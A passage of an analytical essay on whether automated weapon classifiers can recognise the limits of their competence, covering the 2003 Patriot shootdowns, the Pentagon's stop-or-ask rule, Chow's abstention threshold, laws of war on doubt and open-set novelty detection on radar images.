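The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the program was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to spot false alarms.

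In the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command officials attribute the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and report no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry puts less emphasis on the IFF, listing it as one of eight contributory factors.

### The F/A-18

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders kept their launchers on standby after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. The program could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, but it could not launch until a person returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

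On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back from a mission. UPI (2003) reports that avoiding Patriots was among the top concerns in his last e-mail home.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. According to CNA (2018), a US military research organisation, an E-3 early-warning aircraft had tracked two F/A-18s and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but classified them as "unknown" and did not connect its tracks with the E-3's. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. Hawley instead describes a false missile track, later traced to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation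 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), are closer to CNA's account but do not explain how Patriot mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

Hawley writes that the second look failed when the officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. CNA adds that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order. The Washington Post reports an outright order to launch two missiles, so the officer's intention remains uncertain.

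Several people might have questioned the label, but their agreement made it more convincing. One battery reported a missile, the command centre accepted the report, and a second battery then detected a missile too. According to the official summary, this made the operators "increasingly confident". Yet two batteries of the same type, applying similar rules to similar radar data, can easily make the same mistake. The E-3 crew, who had a different view, had correctly identified the aircraft. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study of military risk, Lewis (2018) recognises that data can agree and still be misleading, and proposes procedures that draw on several systems. The F/A-18 case suggests that those systems also need to differ in how they fail.

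### A rare error in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board's task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same thirty days, and the task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

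With so many friendly aircraft, a very low error rate can still make a missile label untrustworthy. If each flight counts as one chance of a mistake, two losses in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. Hawley, however, counts only eleven engagements, so friendly aircraft made up

2 / (2 + 9) = 0.18,

or 18 per cent, of the targets. Had Iraq fired 900 such missiles and Patriot engaged them all, with the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2/902, or about 0.2 per cent. The calculation is crude, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several, but it shows why trust that suits a massive attack can be dangerous on a quiet night. The task force made a similar point when it described the largely automatic protocol as a design for heavy missile attacks and a poor match for Iraq.

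It also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Links between air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

The table sets out what was missing at each step of the two shootdowns.

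| Step | What was missing | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the anti-radiation missile criteria | Limits based on the threat from Iraq, and a warning that the existing ones were too broad | Warning |
| Querying the Tornado | An IFF reply, and the Mode 1 codes for another query | Sensor reading |
| Flying the Tornado home | A cockpit signal that the IFF had failed | Warning |
| Deciding to fire at the Tornado | A good link to people with a wider view of the airspace | Person able to question the label |
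| Tracking the F/A-18 (CNA) | A connection to the E-3's report of a friendly aircraft | Sensor reading |
| Labelling the false track (Hawley) | A way to recognise interference as something other than a missile | Category |
| Readying the launchers | An operator who checked the track and knew what the order would do | Person able to question the label |

### What the case says about classifiers

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* treats the 2003 failures as a precedent for new kinds of error from military AI. They are only a partial precedent for the structural premise, which concerns what training cannot fix, because Patriot's rules were written by hand.

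According to CNA, Patriot first classified the F/A-18 as "unknown" but later changed that to "ballistic missile", so the lack of an "unknown" category does not explain the error. Such a category helps only if the program keeps an object there when the evidence for a known category is poor.

The rule that misclassified the Tornado has more in common with the problem of training on known classes. Its criteria came from a survey of missiles, so they could cover every missile in the survey and still fail to exclude aircraft coming in to land. A person writing rules can leave the same gap as a program learning from examples. But the Tornado was not an unusual object, and its descent fell within the limits of the rule, so a detector that looked only for unusual flight profiles might well have failed to flag it.

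The situation reading of the premise, which concerns misjudged circumstances, fits the Tornado case best. The data on the aircraft's height and course were accurate, but their meaning depended on the location of the air base, the published route home and the possibility of a dead transponder. Someone with the flight schedule and a few moments to spare could have put these together.

The case does not establish that the classifier "cannot" recognise its limits. It would probably have changed the Tornado's label within moments. It would have done so because of new data, without recognising that the earlier label was doubtful, but the correction would have saved the aircraft. Engineers could also have programmed Patriot to account for air bases and return routes.

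People contributed to the failure by setting the criteria, sending the battery into action without its communications equipment and teaching the crew to trust the label. Hawley argues that rote drills made the operators "brittle" like the software, meaning unable to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. An operator who cannot tell when to doubt the label therefore does not satisfy the normative premise. People can also misread an aircraft without deferring to an automatic label, as the crew of USS Vincennes did in 1988.

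Hawley's history also complicates the reply that commanders can know a weapon's limits even if the weapon cannot. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were far fewer objects to mistake for a target. Early studies found the mode's rules too brittle for use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use that mode. Then Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 on the dangers of such automation, and after the 2003 losses a member of the investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The Army had access to knowledge of Patriot's limits, but this did not govern how crews used the weapon.

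### Would better rules have been enough?

A defender of automated weapons can fairly reply that both accidents had ordinary remedies. The RAF inquiry states that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification and the engagement. Tighter criteria might also have prevented them. The RAF's commander-in-chief of Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off. These measures are simple compared with giving a machine a general ability to detect the limits of its knowledge.

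The critic answers that each of these measures repairs a gap that investigators already know about. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Ministry of Defence described the Tornado's circumstances as "unique", but within two weeks a Patriot battery misidentified the F/A-18 as a different type of missile and shot it down. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have changed the criteria for ballistic ones. A rule limited to the missiles Iraq was known to have could have missed one that intelligence had overlooked.

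This answer is strong against repairs that target a single fault, but weaker against broader safeguards. A safe corridor for returning aircraft, which the task force recommended, could protect a jet whether its IFF had lost power or the battery had the wrong codes. A short delay gives people time to notice many kinds of mistake. These measures can work even if nobody foresees the exact fault, but they depend on people following them, as the standby order showed. They also take time, which a crew facing a real missile may not have.

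### Changes to Patriot afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each engagement, and there is often too little time to get it when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

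The Army also added oversight to its engagement decisions and accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. Its instructors now use incidents like those of 2003 and teach trainees to question the system's classifications. The task force had called for more operator control, which would require new software and displays as well as training. Hawley found the changes incomplete because courses were not much longer and soldiers still left their posts before becoming truly proficient. In tests of upgraded software, similar incidents still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

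## Abstention and the rule that a weapon must stop or ask

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders in Iraq kept their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. The US Department of Defense has a general policy with a similar aim, Directive 3000.09. It covers how the armed forces develop, buy, test and use weapons with autonomous functions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 version contains a rule on when a weapon must abstain.

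### What makes the weapon stop

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

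Suppose a commander sends an anti-tank drone to search a square of desert for two hours. If wind carries the drone out of the square, or the two hours run out, it must break off or contact its operator. A clock and a navigation receiver are enough to detect either event. These limits are useful because they reduce the number of unexpected things the drone can encounter. But a harvester that drives into the square after ninety minutes triggers neither limit. The drone can label it "tank" and destroy it while complying with the rule, because the rule depends on limits that people set beforehand, not on how uncertain the drone's identification is.

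The phrase about other constraints, read more generously, could let a commander specify that the drone may attack only while its camera images resemble the ones its engineers trained it on, and must stop when they do not. The directive permits such a constraint but does not require it, and the drone would need a working detector of unfamiliar images to obey it.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a weapon is still within its limits. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, detected by aerial reconnaissance twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones are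 in the right area at the right time, but it is unclear whether they may now hunt the tanks one by one. This would be a good time to ask the operator, but the drones would first have to detect that the formation no longer exists, and a classifier could label every tank correctly without detecting that.

Other parts of the directive come closer to requiring second-order competence. One of the department's ethical principles for AI calls for systems with the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", though the directive does not explain how a system would detect a consequence that nobody had anticipated. The directive gives most of this work to officials, three of whom must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it, unless it belongs to an exempt category. The weapon needs a new review if engineers later modify it so that its targets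 or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. The services must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing.

This is second-order competence at the scale of an institution. It could work well for an army that plans to move its drones from desert to farmland, but it needs staff and is far too slow to catch a single harvester. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. In February 2026 the office that oversees responsible use of military AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions for that work. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, and 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete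 in April. These figures are about administration and don't show how any particular weapon behaves.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

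The deadline fell on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published proposals for it, and press coverage through the autumn gives no sign that the department has issued it. This is only weak evidence that the update has not been issued, because the department does not always announce its revisions. For example, the military approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets in April without disclosing it publicly, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

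That doctrine, which is separate from the directive, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The memorandum's language about removing barriers to rapid deployment worried Senator Ruben Gallego, who wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. Gallego (2026) also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks.

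It is therefore unknown whether the rule on stopping or asking will survive the update, and little is known about how it has worked in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Outsiders who study the wording cannot check how often a weapon has stopped or asked because of it.

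### When a program should refuse to guess

The directive's rule leaves out the weapon's confidence. A designer could add it, and engineers have long had a standard way to do so. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a program that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should decline to choose a label.

Let p be the probability that the program's preferred label is right. A wrong label costs E, abstaining costs A, and a right label costs nothing. If the program acts on its label, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. Abstaining costs A every time. Acting is the cheaper choice when

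(1 − p) × E < A,

which is the same as

p > 1 − A/E.

The threshold therefore depends only on how bad abstaining is compared with an error. If attacking the wrong object is 20 times as bad as holding fire, the weapon should fire only when its confidence exceeds 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.98. The table applies the rule to the tank and the harvester from the earlier example, both of which the classifier labelled "tank" with a confidence of 0.976, and to a vehicle under a tarpaulin, for which its confidence in "tank" is only 0.55.

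| Cost of abstaining : cost of error | Threshold | Vehicle under a tarpaulin (0.55) | Tank (0.976) | Harvester (0.976) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 0.50 | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| 1 : 20 | 0.95 | Hold | Fire | Fire |
| 1 : 50 | 0.98 | Hold | Hold | Hold |

With a threshold of 0.95, the weapon holds fire on the tarpaulin, as a designer would want, because the low score reflects the classifier's uncertainty. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same proportion of refusals. But no threshold can make the weapon hold fire on the harvester and still attack the tank, because the two have the same score. Abstention helps only when the score reflects uncertainty, and the classifier's lack of information about harvesters does not affect the score.

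Chow's proof is sound, but it assumes that p is the probability that the label is right. A softmax score can be that probability only if the object belongs to one of the listed classes.

Someone with outside knowledge could correct for this. Of all the objects in an area that the program would label "tank" at 0.976, some share u are not on its list. If the score is accurate for listed objects, the probability that an object with this label is a tank is 0.976 × (1 − u), which exceeds 0.95 only if u is below about 0.027. So if more than about 27 in every 1,000 such objects are harvesters or other unlisted things, Chow's rule, applied to the corrected probability, requires the weapon to hold fire.

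The correction still treats the tank and the harvester alike, so it spares the farmer only by sparing the tank too. But it does add precision to the reply that commanders can know a weapon's limits, since a commander who knew that harvesting had begun could see that a threshold of 0.95 was no longer safe. She would still have to estimate u, which means estimating the frequency of things that perhaps no one has thought of.

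### Doubt in the laws of war

The law of armed conflict has its own rules on abstaining. The most important are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

Article 50(1) requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, soldiers must presume that it is not.

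Both presumptions apply only in cases of doubt, so a weapon that applied them only when its classifier was uncertain would extend them to the vehicle under the tarpaulin but not to the harvester. The classifier's mistake also creates a second obstacle under Article 52(3). A harvester is normally a civilian object and would probably benefit from that presumption, but it must first be recognised as a harvester, or at least as something civilian.

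A lawyer could answer that doubt in these articles depends on what it is reasonable to believe, not on a soldier's feeling or a machine's number. In 2003, the judges who tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo asked whether it was reasonable, given the information available to the attacker, to believe that the target was a combatant. Under this test, a commander cannot escape the presumption by using a weapon that never registers doubt. She needs a reason to believe the label, and a score of 0.976 provides one only if she also has a reason to believe that everything in the area is on the weapon's list. This rule is better than one that depends on felt doubt, but it moves the question from the weapon to the person who relies on it.

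Article 57 goes further, because part of it applies even when no one is in doubt. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. A soldier who feels certain still has to check, and so does a commander whose classifier reports 0.976. If a second drone with a different kind of sensor is available, the duty may well require her to use it, and it might reveal that the target is a harvester. Rerunning the same classifier on the same image would not reveal this. How much checking is required depends largely on the word "feasible", which armed forces generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, for example, had about a minute and no good link to headquarters, which limited the checks it could make.

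Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This has to become apparent to a person, or at least to a part of the system, that can act on it. If a commander launches a drone that she can neither watch nor recall, and the drone cannot detect that anything is wrong, the duty to cancel will have no practical effect after launch, and the only safeguard will be what she verified beforehand.

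### The cost of holding fire

Chow's rule assigns a penalty to abstention, and for weapons the size of that penalty varies enormously. A loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds a target, can often decline a doubtful one and lose only some battery power and an opportunity to strike. It can look again from another angle or wait for a person to answer. An air-defence battery may have only seconds to decide, and if it holds fire when the missile is real, the people it is defending may die.

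The harm done by holding fire also depends on what the target is. Holding fire does no harm if the target is a friendly jet, but may do a great deal if it is a missile. Suppose a radar track is either a missile that will kill 20 soldiers in their barracks or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, and suppose the interceptor never misses. If p is the chance that it is a missile, firing kills 2 × (1 − p) people on average and holding fire kills 20 × p. Firing kills fewer people on average whenever p is greater than 2/22, or about 0.09. By this count the battery should fire even at a track that is nine times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile.

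Many people will find that hard to accept. Haque proposed his minimum level of certainty with civilians in mind, but the aircrew could ask for one too. It would protect them, but it would sometimes let a missile through. Chow's formula cannot settle whether to set such a minimum, because it takes as given how bad each outcome is and allows any error to be outweighed. The practical problem for the argument about competence is that high stakes for the defenders lower the threshold, which lets the weapon fire on more of the unfamiliar objects to which it gives a middling score.

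The directive allows for some urgency by exempting certain supervised weapons from senior review. They must defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and must select equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot appears to qualify. Exempt weapons must still stop or ask when they cannot keep within their limits. The exemption is reasonable when missiles are arriving in large numbers. In 2003, however, no saturation attack was under way when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft, though each crew believed that time was critical.

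A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 gives more weight to the risk of delay. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of waiting for counter-drone systems alongside the risk of using them, and any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum concerns how quickly units get the equipment and does not change the rules for using it. But requiring officials to justify a refusal raises, in Chow's terms, the penalty for abstaining.

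### Asking someone who is also certain

It is useful for a weapon to contact its operator only if the operator has, or can get, information the weapon lacks. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a case in which he had plenty of information but no warning that he was wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

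An instruction to abstain when in doubt would not have helped, because by his account all the information he had pointed the same way. If a weapon had asked him for permission at that moment, he would presumably have given it. One officer's recollection of a single engagement shows that people, as well as machines, can be certain without good grounds, but it cannot show how often such errors occur.

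Ramos draws a different lesson. He thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat because he believes it cannot judge intent and context as soldiers do. His story supports the first view better than the second. He needed a source that could contradict the others, and a person or a program could have served that purpose equally well.

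### When no one can answer

Asking also requires a working communications link, which an enemy has every reason to jam. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* repeats a Ukrainian developer's claim, reported in June 2026, that ten "Terminator" drones lost their link and then used their onboard software to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. Devitt thought a drone in this position might have to withdraw. In war there is often pressure to let it continue, because an enemy could otherwise defeat it by jamming the link.

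On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that people who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image-recognition software. The software appeared to have picked out a specific target visually, probably the station's propane tanks. Homeland Security Newswire adds that the drone had cameras but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, and that Ukrainian air-defence commanders therefore concluded that it was fully autonomous.

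If they are right, the drone could not have asked anyone anything, so a rule that a weapon must stop or ask would require a drone like this to stop. It could have broken off the attack by itself only under conditions its makers had programmed in advance, and its operators could not have called off the attack even if they had learned that civilians were at the pumps.

The evidence is weaker than some of the commentary suggests. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined a wreck, and an explosion could have destroyed any antenna. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. Accounts also differ on how much people decided. Outlook India reports that operators directed the drone to the petrol station itself, while Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* says they programmed it only to fly towards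 the area.

If the operators chose the petrol station and the software found the propane tanks they wanted to hit, the classifier may have worked as its makers intended, and the fault lies with the people who sent it to a place full of civilians. If they chose only an area, the software may have misclassified the tanks as something military, which could be a case of unrecognised ignorance. No public account establishes what the software was set to detect, how confident its classification was, or whether any condition would have made it turn away.

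## Novelty flags tested on military radar images

Chow's rule for abstaining works only if a classifier's confidence falls when its answers get worse. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which this did not happen. His account appears in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) shared with its readers that December. An experimental target recogniser first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence implied that it was right 90 per cent of the time.

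These figures come from one officer's spoken summary, and the 90 per cent could be an average confidence score or the share of answers with a high score. Either way, a rule to act only when confidence exceeded 0.8, for example, would have let many wrong answers through.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. More overhead images would presumably have helped, but armed forces often have many images from one viewpoint and few from any other, and they cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles whenever they like. Some gaps in the data will remain, so a signal that a program has reached one would be useful. In Simpson's example, the engineers had built the program to find these missiles, and only the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had changed. A novelty flag for a weapon should respond to changes like these as well as to new kinds of object, but most of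 the research below concerns the latter.

### Adding "unknown" to the list

According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), one challenge in open-set recognition is to recognise unknown objects precisely while still labelling known ones accurately. In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues defined open space risk, which measures the danger of labelling unknown objects as known ones.

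Images can be represented as points on a map, with similar images close together. The training images of tanks form one cluster and those of trucks another. A closed-set classifier divides the whole map between its classes, including regions with no training images, so it labels a harvester as a tank if the harvester's image falls in an empty region on the tank side of the border. Open space risk is the proportion of the area assigned to known classes that lies far from any training image. Engineers can reduce it by drawing a boundary around each cluster and labelling everything outside these boundaries "unknown".

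Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that the definition does not specify how to measure distance, or on which map. Their five-step method, OpenMax, uses the raw scores that a network computes just before softmax.

1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep the raw scores of those it labels correctly.
2. Average these scores for each class, which gives a typical set of scores for a tank, a truck and so on.
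3. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances (the largest 20 in their experiments). The curve converts any distance into a probability that an image is an outlier.
4. For a new image, reduce the scores of the leading classes according to how far the image lies from their averages, and give the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown".
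5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning label's probability is too low.

This method can distinguish the tank from the harvester in the first worked example, where softmax gave both a confidence of 0.976. The tank image had raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, and the harvester had 4, 0 and −1. Suppose the average training tank also scores 6, 2 and 1. The tank image is then at distance 0 from the average, while the harvester's distance is the square root of 2² + 2² + 2², or about 3.5. If few training tanks were that far from the average, the curve might reduce the harvester's tank score to 30 per cent of its original value, leaving 1.2 for "tank" and moving 2.8 to "unknown". The table adjusts only the leading class to keep the arithmetic short.

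| Label | Tank image: adjusted score | Probability | Harvester image: adjusted score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 6 | 0.973 | 1.2 | 0.157 |
| Truck | 2 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Artillery gun | 1 | 0.007 | −1 | 0.017 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0.002 | 2.8 | 0.778 |

A weapon using OpenMax would attack the tank and hold fire on the harvester, which no confidence threshold could achieve. If the structural premise means that a network can't flag unfamiliar objects because it has no label for them, this result refutes it, since a modest addition to an ordinary network supplies that label.

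Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 photographs of the thousand kinds of object their network was trained to recognize, 15,000 photographs of other kinds, and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool such networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 correctly than softmax with the best available threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points.

Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but the proof concerns distances between raw scores. If a network gives a harvester the same raw scores as the average tank, the distance is zero and OpenMax accepts the label "tank". Smith's warning about proofs of correctness applies here, because the guarantee holds only within the network's description of the image. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that their method will probably not reject close variants of known classes, such as an unfamiliar species of shark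 when the network was trained on several others.

### How often a flag would be right

Two rates describe a flag at a given setting: the share of novel objects it catches and the share of known objects it flags by mistake. Suppose a weapon's flag catches 90 per cent of novel objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of known ones, and the weapon encounters 20 novel objects and 980 known ones. The flag catches 18 of the novel objects, misses 2, and wrongly flags 49 known ones. The operator receives 67 flags, of which 18 are correct.

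This is a large improvement on a closed-set classifier, which would have put a known label on all 20. But only 27 per cent of the flags are correct. An operator who has checked dozens of ordinary trucks may start to approve whatever comes next, much as the Patriot crews had learned to trust their system's labels. The share of correct flags changes with the number of novel objects.

| Novel objects in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Known objects wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
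|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 82% |

Where unfamiliar vehicles are common, a flag is more likely to be correct, but more of them also go unflagged. The same flagging method could therefore be a nuisance in a desert and inadequate in a farming district at harvest time.

Researchers usually report other measures. *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of known images, then reports the share of novel images that the detector also accepts. The paper calls this share the false positive rate because it uses "positive" to mean known. The flag in the example would have a false positive rate of 10 per cent.

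The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) interprets it as the probability that a known image gets a higher familiarity score than a novel one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because the measure compares one known image with one novel image, it does not depend on how rare novel objects are, so the flag would have the same AUROC in every row of the table. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead when one group is much more common than the other.

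### Known and withheld vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. The standard test for recognising vehicles in such images is MSTAR, a public collection that two US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. It covers ten vehicles, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on 3,671 MSTAR images. The network correctly labelled 99.1 per cent of another 3,203.

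Researchers test a novelty flag on the same collection by leaving some vehicles out of training and including them in the test. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on a self-propelled howitzer, an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car and two personnel carriers. They withheld two tanks, a bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun. They then plotted the network's highest softmax confidence for each of 3,502 test images covering all ten vehicles.

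The boundary between known and withheld vehicles was clear. A plain softmax score, which failed on the harvester, separated most of the withheld vehicles from the known ones. Advocates of the structural premise have to accept this as evidence against the blanket claim that a machine cannot recognize the limits of its competence.

Lee and Kim then swapped the two groups, training on the tanks, bulldozer, truck and anti-aircraft gun and withholding the rest. The boundary became much less distinct, even though the image collection and network design were the same. A good result for one set of withheld vehicles is therefore poor evidence about another. In war, the enemy also influences which unfamiliar vehicles appear.

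In each version, Lee and Kim used all the test data to choose the threshold that best separated known from unknown vehicles. A crew could not do this, because it would need labelled images of the unknown vehicles in advance. Lee and Kim warn that a threshold tuned on a few samples becomes less accurate as a detector encounters more kinds of unknown target.

To make the separation more stable, they propose using differences between images. The network describes each image with a list of numbers, called features. Subtracting one image's features from another's should cancel whatever the two images share, such as echoes from the surrounding ground. They report promising results on MSTAR, but by their own reasoning, the cancellation depends on the images coming from similar scenes, as MSTAR's do.

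*A Global Model Approach* reports an average over many rounds, so its results don't rely on a single choice of withheld vehicles. In each round, its program picks seven of the ten vehicles at random as known and treats the other three as novel. Detection of the withheld vehicles improved significantly when the network had more labelled examples of each known vehicle, which counts against the claim that no amount of training can help. But detection of images from other collections stayed about the same, and averaging over random choices mixes easy cases with hard ones.

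Wildlife photographs show more clearly how much this mixing can hide, because the biological family tree provides a scale of resemblance. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on 210,323 photographs of 745 bird species and then showed them other, increasingly distant species. For the closest relatives the AUROC was only 0.68, so in almost a third of comparisons with a familiar bird, the unfamiliar one got the higher familiarity score. Detection generally improved for more distant relatives. Lang and colleagues call it the "familiarity trap" when a network confuses a novel category with a similar known one with high confidence.

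If radar detectors have the same weakness, a flag that easily catches a fishing boat might still miss a tracked bulldozer, a civilian object that a weapon is more likely to mistake for a tank and attack. If the flag caught 50 per cent of such lookalikes, it would miss 10 of the 20 novel objects in the example of 1,000 encounters.

### The vehicle or the ground around it

High scores on MSTAR may also reflect the ground around the vehicles. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, in both training and testing, which removed the vehicle and left a border 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Earlier researchers had found the same effect, which occurs because a vehicle's training and test images show the same ground.

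Shaya did not test novelty flags, but the finding is a reason to doubt tests that withhold MSTAR vehicles from training. If a network partly identifies a vehicle by the ground it stands on, a flag may catch a withheld vehicle because the ground is unfamiliar. A harvester on the same ground as the training tanks would not provide this clue. Researchers could check for this by blanking out the withheld vehicles and seeing whether the flag still catches the images.

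*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argues that MSTAR's conditions are too ideal to show that the recognition problem has been solved. It introduces a harder collection, with images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes. It was 96.8 per cent accurate on unseen images from those scenes and 22.8 per cent accurate in the other three. The background caused some of the errors, since accuracy in those three scenes rose to 30.8 per cent when he trained and tested the network with the background blanked out.

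He also varied the radar's downward viewing angle, as in the Air Force example. He kept the amount of training data constant, and average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

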